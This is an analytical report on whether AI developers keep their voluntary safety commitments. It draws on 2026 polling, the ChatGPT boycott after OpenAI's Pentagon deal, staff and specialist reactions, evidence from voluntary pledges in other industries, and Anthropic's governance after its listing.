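In 12 of these 16 rows, the company weakened, missed or deleted its commitment. This share is not a reliable estimate of how often AI developers break their promises, because people notice broken promises much more often than kept ones. Suppose companies made 200 promises and broke 20 of them, a failure rate of 10%. If journalists and researchers wrote about 18 of the broken promises and only nine of the 180 kept ones, a list drawn from their work would have a failure rate of two-thirds. Anthropic's appointment of a Responsible Scaling Officer is in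 the table only because Williams and Freund mention it among the minor commitments that survived each revision up to version 2.2, and later reviewers found the post still in place.

The count also depends on how one divides the promises. Google's pledge is one row here but would be two if weapons and surveillance were listed separately, just as Wang and colleagues split eight commitments into 30 indicators. The rows also don't carry equal weight, since appointing an officer is far easier for a company than stopping work on its main product. Some of the promises that companies have kept so far have never been tested, and the companies may still break them.

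For the same reason, the table can't show how long a promise typically lasts. Google's pledge lasted 80 months, Anthropic's 29 and OpenAI's compute pledge 10, but averaging these figures would leave out every promise still in force. It would also make young companies' promises look short-lived, because a company founded in 2023, such as xAI, can't yet have broken a promise after keeping it for seven years.

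To calculate a real failure rate, someone would have to list every commitment when a company made it and follow the whole list for a fixed period. The White House study comes closest, because the government fixed the list before anyone knew the outcome. But the study covered only what companies chose to publish, and only at a single point in time.

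## How the public, customers, staff and specialists respond

A broken commitment can damage a company's reputation only among people who know the company, hear about the change and care about it. Most of the public knows too little about Anthropic for that to happen. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which uses daily surveys by the polling firm Morning Consult, found that in March and April 2026, soon after heavy news coverage of Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, 73% of American adults had no opinion on whether to trust the company. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 47%. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found in May that most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart.

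### The public: three polls that name the companies

Much of the polling on AI doesn't mention companies. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes became less positive this year after two years of improvement. A company's rating may therefore fall just because people have become more negative about AI in general.

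Three repeated polls name the companies. Harris asks Americans to rate well-known firms on qualities such as trust and character, and Axios (2026) publishes the ranking. Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing". YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) asks adults who have used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they "like/prefer using the most".

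| Poll | Sample and dates | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris (Axios) | About 325 people per company who say they know it; 6–22 March 2025 and 13 February–3 March 2026 | Outside the top 25 in 2025; "very good" in 2026 | 15th in 2026, its first year in the poll |
| Morning Consult (Laughlin) | 700 to 5,000 surveys per brand each month; April 2025 and April 2026 | Gemini's net trust up 6 points | Net trust up 1.4 points |
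| YouGov | Recent users of generative AI; February and July 2026 | Preference for Gemini up 6.8 points | Preference for Claude up 0.8 points |

None of these polls isolates the effect of a changed commitment.

The Axios Harris poll comes closest to measuring how the public responded to Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The poll ranked Google 17th in 2024, but the company was missing from the top 25 reported in Chain Store Age (2025), which was based on interviews held a month after the decision. This might be a penalty for dropping the pledge, but Google's rank has often moved a long way without any such event. Google was 35th in 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Tech titans dominate Axios Harris rankings* (2023), and had the largest fall of any company in 2021, according to Axios' *Most industries' reputations are rising, except Big Tech's*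 (2021).

Any penalty was also short-lived. Google scored in the 70s out of 100 in Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?* (Giles, 2026) reports that its parent, Alphabet, scored about 78 or more in 2026. Harris had changed its formula by then, and 77 of the 100 companies did better than the year before. The attributes it removed included "Values", so the ranking is a poorer guide to ethical reputation than before.

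Google's classified agreement of 27 April 2026 came too late to affect Harris's results and only three days before Morning Consult's figures end. Only YouGov compares results from before and after the agreement, and Gemini gained more than any other tool in that comparison. YouGov links this gain to Google's product announcements and the brand's growing visibility. People can like a product and distrust its maker, so Google may still have lost some ethical reputation, but evidently not enough to stop Gemini's rise.

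Harris surveyed people both before and after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February and refused the Pentagon's terms two days later. It published one score for the whole period, and The Washington Times (2026) notes that Anthropic had never been in the poll before. Anthropic's 15th place, far above OpenAI's 68th, therefore shows that it had a good reputation among people who knew the company, but does not show whether that reputation was improving or declining.

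Morning Consult found in spring 2026 that 17% of adults trusted Anthropic and 9% distrusted it. Net trust, the gap between the two, rose by 1.4 points over a year, which could easily be chance. Even if Morning Consult had surveyed 5,000 people in each month compared, its maximum, random error could move the result by about two points in either direction. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over the same year, so Anthropic at least did no worse than its rivals.

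### Agreeing with Anthropic is different from trusting it

Polls about the Pentagon dispute were more favorable to Anthropic. On 25 February, the day before Anthropic's refusal, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% thought the companies should have to give the military full access. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

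Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a poll that described the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth, the defence secretary, to 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March. Overall, 47% supported Anthropic and 31% supported Hegseth. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

In the Harris poll, Anthropic's general reputation scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point, while OpenAI's differed by 12 (Axios, 2026). If Americans had judged Anthropic by the dispute, its scores should have split along the same party lines. Harris finished interviewing on 3 March, so the news may not have had time to affect the results. More likely, most people rated the company on something else, such as its product.

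The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports an August CNBC Generation Lab poll in which more than three-quarters of 18- to 34-year-olds did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman. A single poll can't show that trust in Amodei fell, and young Americans are unusually sceptical of the whole industry. Still, whatever credit Anthropic earned in February had not led this group to trust Amodei more than Altman.

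### Customers: the boycott of ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems on Friday 27 February 2026, hours after the government cut Anthropic off. The deal was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons earlier that week (Fortune, 2026), so the signing looked like a betrayal. Critics urged ChatGPT's users to switch to Claude. By Saturday, Claude led the US download chart (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

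The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ChatGPT's one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775% that day. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the app rose by 295%, and that downloads fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday (eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*). But Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose by almost 4% that Sunday, to about 312,000, while Claude's rose by 69%, to about 186,000. Both firms found that Claude's downloads surged, but they disagree on whether ChatGPT's fell that Sunday.

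The 295% rise in uninstalls means roughly four times the usual number, which could still be a small share of users. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, then about four in a thousand did so that weekend.

On the Monday, Altman told staff that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Fortune (2026). He apologised for rushing it and for how it looked, and OpenAI amended the contract but kept it. The original restrictions on surveilling Americans had covered only private information. The new ones also covered "commercially acquired" data, which Amodei had worried about. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticised Google's terms, thought OpenAI's did seem to guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, but warned that unpublished clauses might undermine this.

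Even so, critics got a written concession in three days. Their criticism affected the developer's conduct sooner than any poll could have detected.

### How much of the surge lasted

Claude kept some of its new users. In *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting*, Pink compares two Morning Consult surveys taken about four months apart, the first in January 2026. Awareness of Claude rose from about 27% to 39%, and active use rose from about 5% to 9%. Among people earning over $100,000, active use doubled to 17%. Elon Musk's Grok also became much better known but gained only 1.5 points in active use, so publicity alone doesn't explain Claude's growth.

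ChatGPT hardly suffered from the boycott. Its American desktop visitors rose by 18.9% to 33.9 million in March, the first full month of the boycott, according to Comscore (2026). That was slightly slower than the 21.3% growth for all the major chatbots together. By July, YouGov found that the share of AI users who preferred ChatGPT had fallen by a considerable 5.9 points since February. But if anger about the Pentagon had caused the drop, Claude should have gained the most. Instead, Gemini gained more than eight times as much as Claude, even though Google had by then accepted terms that legal experts considered weaker than OpenAI's.

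People also have ordinary reasons to choose Claude. It had the most satisfied current and former users of any assistant in YouGov's surveys from March to July, with a net score of 56.2 against 46.5 for Gemini, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026). Its share of American chatbot app use was also growing before the dispute, from 1.5% in August 2025 to 4% in February 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia cited in Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off*.

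The same article uses business spending as evidence that the refusal benefited Anthropic. Data from Ramp, which processes companies' purchases, show that 56% of organisations paying for generative AI used Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. But the article appeared within about a week of the refusal, so nearly all of that rise must have come before it. Trust may have contributed to the rise. In research by Morning Consult, business buyers saw Anthropic as trustworthy and well governed, but were less convinced that it delivers measurable results. Buyers who want a supplier that keeps data safe do not necessarily want one that would pause development.

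Google's agreement in April met no comparable boycott. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who judged its terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's, told Nolan it was disappointing that they had drawn less debate. Google had the advantage of signing later, when such deals were no longer news, and it hadn't publicly taken Anthropic's side a few days before signing. Its services are also harder to give up than a single app.

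Customers therefore briefly punished a visible reversal when they could easily switch to a good substitute. They showed no sign of punishing Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment in the same week. Digiday attributes this to people responding to the visible dispute and missing the policy details, which fits the rest of these figures.

### Staff: who joins and who leaves

Anthropic entered 2026 in a strong position with engineers. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), from the venture capital firm SignalFire, put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures fit the idea that a reputation for being careful attracts staff, but Anthropic's fast growth and increasingly valuable shares could also have attracted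 them. The figures predate the events of 2026, so they can't show how staff reacted to those events.

In 2026, OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over its Pentagon deal. At Google, where staff letters had failed to stop a similar deal in April, Turner left in June and the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October. Anthropic's best-known loss was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined that year because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September over safety concerns, making headlines around the world. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon warned more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters that the company was being reckless in continuing to develop advanced AI.

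Anthropic's reputation first helped the company by attracting Coxon, then hurt it by making his resignation news. It would surprise nobody if a researcher left an indifferent company over safety. Resignations are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that hires people who worry about catastrophe will have more of them resign over that worry, even if it behaves better than its rivals.

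A low number of resignations does not prove that staff are content. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and The Week cites a report that the listing made nearly all of them millionaires. Some may stay for the money, and others because they think they can do more good inside the company. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are a small sample, but retention figures would not show the change they describe, because new hires can weaken a culture even if nobody leaves.

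### The break with safety specialists

For most of its history, Anthropic had the support of people who study AI risk, many of whom had friends or former colleagues there. In the months before the listing, some prominent figures turned against it publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for developers, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

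An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a race to the top by showing that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained "true to our vision". This answers a charge of bad faith, but Adler's remark can be read as a different charge, that a company at the front of the race is dangerous however sincere it is. On that reading, Anthropic could be both the most careful developer and the most likely to cause a disaster, because it is closest to the systems that could cause one. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute in summer 2026 still ranked Anthropic first.

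It is also unclear how much the dropped pause commitment had to do with the break. The protesters in November wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more powerful AI without human help. Anthropic's research had been speeding up, and the company might have faced the same protest even if it had kept its old policy. But it could once have cited the pause commitment in reply. The loss is hard to doubt, but its size is unknown, because Adler's "many researchers" are his acquaintances and nobody has polled safety specialists before and after February 2026.

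Anthropic seems to have gained standing with consumers while losing it with specialists. In the same week of February, it made a refusal that consumers could admire and a deletion that specialists had reason to resent, and each group paid attention mainly to the event that concerned it. Consumers bring in more revenue, but careful customers, journalists and legislators would ask specialists for their judgement, so losing specialists' support may hurt Anthropic more later than it has so far.

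### Experiments on broken ethical claims

In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Wagner, Lutz and Weitz tested how people react when a company's conduct contradicts its statements about social responsibility. They gave participants a company's statement and a report of contradictory conduct, and varied the order. People saw more hypocrisy when the statement came first than when the company made it afterwards, in response. The inconsistency raised perceived hypocrisy in both orders, so an ethical statement could leave a company worse off. Perceived hypocrisy made people less likely to believe the company was socially responsible and lowered their overall opinion of it. Showing people a mild version of the criticism beforehand softened their reaction.

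*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan and colleagues, 2017) examines why people react so harshly to hypocrisy. In five studies, participants judged fictional people who condemned some wrongdoing. Condemning it made a person seem more moral than simply claiming to behave well did. If the person turned out to do the same thing, participants thought worse of them than of someone who had lied directly about their own behaviour. But they did not think badly of people who condemned the act while admitting that they sometimes did it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people resent the false impression of virtue more than the gap between values and conduct.

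That theory fits OpenAI's bad weekend well. Altman had earned credit by endorsing Anthropic's limits, then appeared to give them up for commercial gain. The theory also suggests why Anthropic's openness about its rewrite may have helped, but only to a point. The company admitted in February that it would no longer promise to pause, which is what an honest hypocrite would do. But by Williams and Freund's account, it had spent the previous two and a half years letting people think the promise was firmer than it was. People who had believed the promise, and perhaps taken a job because of it, had the most reason to feel deceived. The exceptions in the older policy could have served as the kind of advance warning that Wagner and colleagues tested if Anthropic had not left the broadest one in a footnote.

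These experiments apply only partly to AI companies. Participants in Jordan's studies judged individuals, and people may expect less of a corporation. Participants also give up nothing by stating an opinion on a questionnaire, whereas customers who leave a useful product lose its benefits. The largest difference is that experimenters show every participant both the promise and the breach, which makes q, the chance of noticing in the reputation condition, equal to 1. Among the American public q is far lower, at least for a change in a policy document, and most people did not notice Google's deletion or Anthropic's. The experiments are a better guide to what specialists and staff will do, because these groups read both versions.

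## How voluntary pledges have lasted in other industries

AI developers have made too few commitments, over too few years, for anyone to tell how long they usually last. Companies in other industries have made voluntary pledges for decades, and researchers have followed hundreds of those companies at a time.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most of the public saw no difference between one company and another. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

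The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but they chose by how much and could comply by using less office paper. They also graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

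*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members. King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that factories file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then calculated whether each factory released more or less than expected for its size and line of business.

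Large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name, joined more often than others. So did companies that polluted more than similar firms. Members then cleaned up no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they were slower. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Its progress sped up after 1990, but only because non-members improved faster than before.

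These results have weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The models also explained only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

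The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. With a different method, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates are of fewer accidents.

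A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, members kept the part of the promise that also protected themselves. AI developers similarly have a stronger incentive to prevent failures that embarrass them in front of customers than to reduce risks that fall on everyone else.

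The association later replaced its old codes with a new management system, and from 2005 it required every member to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Perhaps the certifiers mostly confirmed that a company had a management system, which it can have while polluting as much as before. Given these findings, a federal report cited in King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) looks optimistic in saying that his research with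 Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise".

### Nuclear power, where self-regulation worked

King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators set standards for one another. They cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The institute was backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice shared its assessment of an operator with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The industry also had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent money on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a careless rival.

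This evidence covers one industry and rests largely on one scholar's judgement, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to investigate individual companies.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate climate targets allow a fairer count than the list of AI commitments, because the companies announced the targets and their end year before anyone knew the outcome. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) traced 1,041 firms with targets for 2020.

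| Outcome | Firms | Share | News coverage found, excluding press releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 14 articles |
| Missed | 88 | 8% | 3 firms |
| No outcome reported | 320 | 31% | None |

Some of the 320 firms may have met their targets without saying so. The success rate would be 61% if none of them did and 92% if all of them did. Even at the lower figure, most firms succeeded, but companies chose their own targets and could choose easy ones. Some may also have met their targets by accident, because the pandemic closed much of the world economy in 2020.

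Finnair's financial statements for 2020 did not mention its climate target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had replaced it with two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Lu and colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed. Only 26 of the 78 acknowledged falling short, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about failing. The three firms whose failures reached the news had already admitted them, so journalists apparently uncovered none independently. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings.

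The press covered new targets widely, and rating agencies counted them in a company's favour. A firm could therefore improve its reputation by announcing a target and lose almost nothing by missing it.

In the earlier example of the reputation condition, the audience noticed half of all breaches, and the company kept its promise if breaking it would earn the company less than $180 million. If people could learn of a breach only from the news, they would have a 3 in 88 chance of noticing it, and that limit would fall to about $12 million.

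### The Business Roundtable's promise to everyone

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives. They committed to deliver value to all their stakeholders, including workers, suppliers and communities. Since 1997 the association had held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders.

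For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to deliver value to all stakeholders. In the two years after the pledge, 105 of these companies updated their governance guidelines, which set out whose interests directors should serve. Nine changed the wording on the company's purpose, while 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the pledge's first anniversary and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests.

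Shareholders of 26 companies that had signed the statement also proposed that their company act on it. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most replied that signing had not required them to change anything.

A company can treat its staff better without rewriting its guidelines. The signatories could also have meant that they already treated everyone well, in which case their records should have been better than those of similar firms. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) tested this in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* by comparing 141 signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted so that the two groups matched in size, profitability, debt and other respects.

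Signatories of the 2019 statement were 21 percentage points more likely than non-signatories to have broken federal rules in a given year. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones. It did not narrow between 2018 and 2020.

Matching can't remove every difference between companies. Inspectors have more chances to find a fault at a firm with many factories, for example, than at an equally valuable firm with few. This is less of a problem for the finding that signatories did not improve, because a company's number of factories changes little in two years. But one year is a short time to reform a large company, and 2020 was an unusual year. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they compared 2017–18 with 2020–21, but they acknowledge that signatories might still improve later.

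*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) is more favourable. It found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher scores for their treatment of workers, communities and the environment, and some of these scores rose further after 2019.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored the signatories well, but cite evidence that these scores depend more on how much a company discloses than on what it does. Audits of AI companies may have the same weakness. The Russia result is harder to dismiss because it isn't based on ratings, though the effect was small.

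Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing a pledge is evidence that a chief executive is sincere, because one who doesn't mean it risks public shame later. The argument is sound in theory, but the emissions study suggests that this risk is small unless somebody checks whether companies keep their pledges.

### Missions after a stock market listing

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corporation in 2012, a status the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. When Etsy prepared to go public in 2015, it was about to become the second B Corporation to do so, and the largest, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Etsy's IPO* (2015).

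To keep its certificate, Etsy had to become a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware, where it was incorporated, had created in August 2013. B Lab gave companies there four years to adopt the form. Deccan Herald reported at the time of the listing that Etsy had no plans to do so.

Etsy could have changed its legal form much more easily before it listed. Posner (2015) notes that some of its largest shareholders had agreed to vote for the change if the board proposed it, but that this obligation ended with the listing. After that, the law at the time required approval from 90% of the new public shareholders, although Delaware was considering an easier rule.

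HuffPost reported in 2016 that Etsy was the first US company to renew its B Corp certificate after going public. But in November 2017, Etsy's new chief executive, Josh Silverman, announced that the company would give it up. He called conversion to a different corporate structure "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies", in a statement reprinted in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*. Fortune's *Etsy gets more businesslike but not without losses* (2017) described the certificate as one sacrifice in his effort to steady the company's finances.

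Silverman was open about the change, but his reason was not new, since Etsy had known about the deadline before it went public. In place of B Lab's assessment, he offered goals that Etsy set for itself. Etsy would report its progress publicly and tie the goals to managers' performance goals, including his own. Anthropic made a similar exchange when it replaced its pause commitment with a roadmap of its own goals. Etsy lost the outside check on its mission, but it did not abandon the mission and has kept up the reporting. Its *Governance & Impact Reporting* page points to social and environmental results in its annual report for 2025.

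Natura, a Brazilian cosmetics company, obtained B Corporation certification after listing on the Brazilian stock exchange, according to ImpactAlpha. A listing therefore doesn't have to end a company's social mission, and a listed company may even accept new outside scrutiny. But the certification doesn't show that Natura gave up a large profit to meet the standard.

Two companies are too few to estimate a survival rate from. The record for public benefit corporations is also short, because none had yet gone public when Etsy prepared its offering in 2015. A proper study would have to follow every such company from its first day of trading, including those that later failed or were taken over.

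### What helped pledges last, and how AI compares

Of the possible reasons voluntary pledges last, sanctions have the best evidence, which comes from comparing nuclear power with chemicals. Trade associations can rarely impose sanctions, partly because competition law often limits how far rivals may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. AI developers would face the same problem if they tried to enforce a shared safety standard among themselves. California can fine developers for breaking a published safety framework, but this is a much weaker sanction than the power to close a nuclear plant.

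Outside checks alone did little for chemical companies, but King found that more successful programmes often combined them with pressure from regulators or campaigners and a forum for revising the rules. The need for such a forum suggests that a lasting programme must be able to change, so revising an AI policy is not in itself a sign of failure. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more useful than a pass-or-fail certificate because METR publishes its reasons for disagreeing, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

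Measurable targets let outsiders count failures, though the emissions study shows that they don't guarantee success. Nobody could say exactly when a company had failed to "deliver value" to a community. Even a measurable target is not enough if the company keeps the results to itself, as OpenAI did with its pledge of computing power for safety research, much like the firms whose emissions targets disappeared.

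There is less evidence on whether committed owners make a mission last longer. Some of Etsy's early shareholders had promised it votes that it could not expect from public investors, but Etsy listed without calling on them, so its case doesn't answer the question. Anthropic avoided Etsy's particular difficulty because it was already a public benefit corporation when it filed its prospectus.

AI developers today resemble the chemical companies of the 1980s in several ways. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that such codes arise in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Most Americans can't tell AI companies apart, so a careless developer can damage the reputation of careful ones and also benefit from it. Like the chemical codes, frontier safety frameworks mostly describe procedures and let each company set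 its own limits. Heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, and the AI developers whose models pose the greatest danger likewise have the most to gain from looking responsible, so signing a pledge isn't proof of good conduct.

Hundreds of firms quietly dropped their climate targets, but an AI developer would find it hard to drop a well-known pledge as quietly. Specialists watch AI companies' written policies far more closely than journalists watched emissions targets, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's deletions have already drawn scrutiny.

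Conduct is much harder to check in AI than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American factories had to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers file no comparable public figures on how dangerous their models are or how well their safeguards work. If their safety frameworks had as little effect as the chemical codes had on pollution, outsiders might not be able to tell.

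Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power did, which should make agreement and monitoring easier. But those companies compete for customers, staff and investment in a way that nuclear operators did not, so each has more to lose by being careful when the others are not.

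## What binds Anthropic as a public company, compared with Google

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors who bought the shares have almost no say in how Anthropic's leaders run the company.

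### A duty that only shareholders can enforce

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. In July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of public benefit corporations must weigh other interests too (Gadinis 2026). If Anthropic's board held back a profitable model because it was dangerous, shareholders could not win a lawsuit just by showing that the decision cost them money.

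The duty does more to protect careful directors than to restrain careless ones. Under Delaware law, a director fulfils it by making an informed decision, free of conflicts of interest, that some sensible person could approve. A board that read a worrying risk assessment and released the model anyway would probably pass that test. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances competing interests, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investment funds could meet that condition, but the people a dangerous model might harm cannot sue under this rule, even though the board is supposed to consider them.

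Delaware also requires Anthropic to give shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has served its public purpose. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei promises a statement every year. The report ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic chose the report's five goals and assessed its own progress towards them.

Axios called Anthropic's legal form a bigger deal than Google's "Don't be evil". This is right in that shareholders can sue directors over the form but not over a motto. But the form mostly allows, rather than requires, Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit, and it leaves that choice to the directors.

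### Who chooses the directors

The holders of two special shares decide who sits on Anthropic's board. The seven founders jointly hold the first, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's ordinary holding at about 240 million shares, which implies that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Anthropic warned public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

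The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other share, called Class T, and uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. Anthropic has enlarged the Trust's role since 2023. At that time, the trustees were to elect one of five directors at first and a majority only later, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Trustees own no Anthropic stock and choose their own successors.

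So people with no financial stake can choose most of the board, which is unusual for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. But their majority is thin, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one of the Trust's four seats carries additional approval requirements, which leaves three it can fill freely. In early October 2026, one of the four seats was vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The Trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

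According to the prospectus, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise, and certain Risk Reports need their approval. Otherwise their influence depends on whom they put on the board. In late October the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

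It is also unclear who would settle a dispute over a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's position is clearer because, under its agreement with California's attorney general, a committee of its nonprofit can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

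Ending the Trust would require the consent of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR, so any one founder could block this. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees have a special class of stock that votes on a few protected matters, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that they lose this stock if they go to work for a rival.

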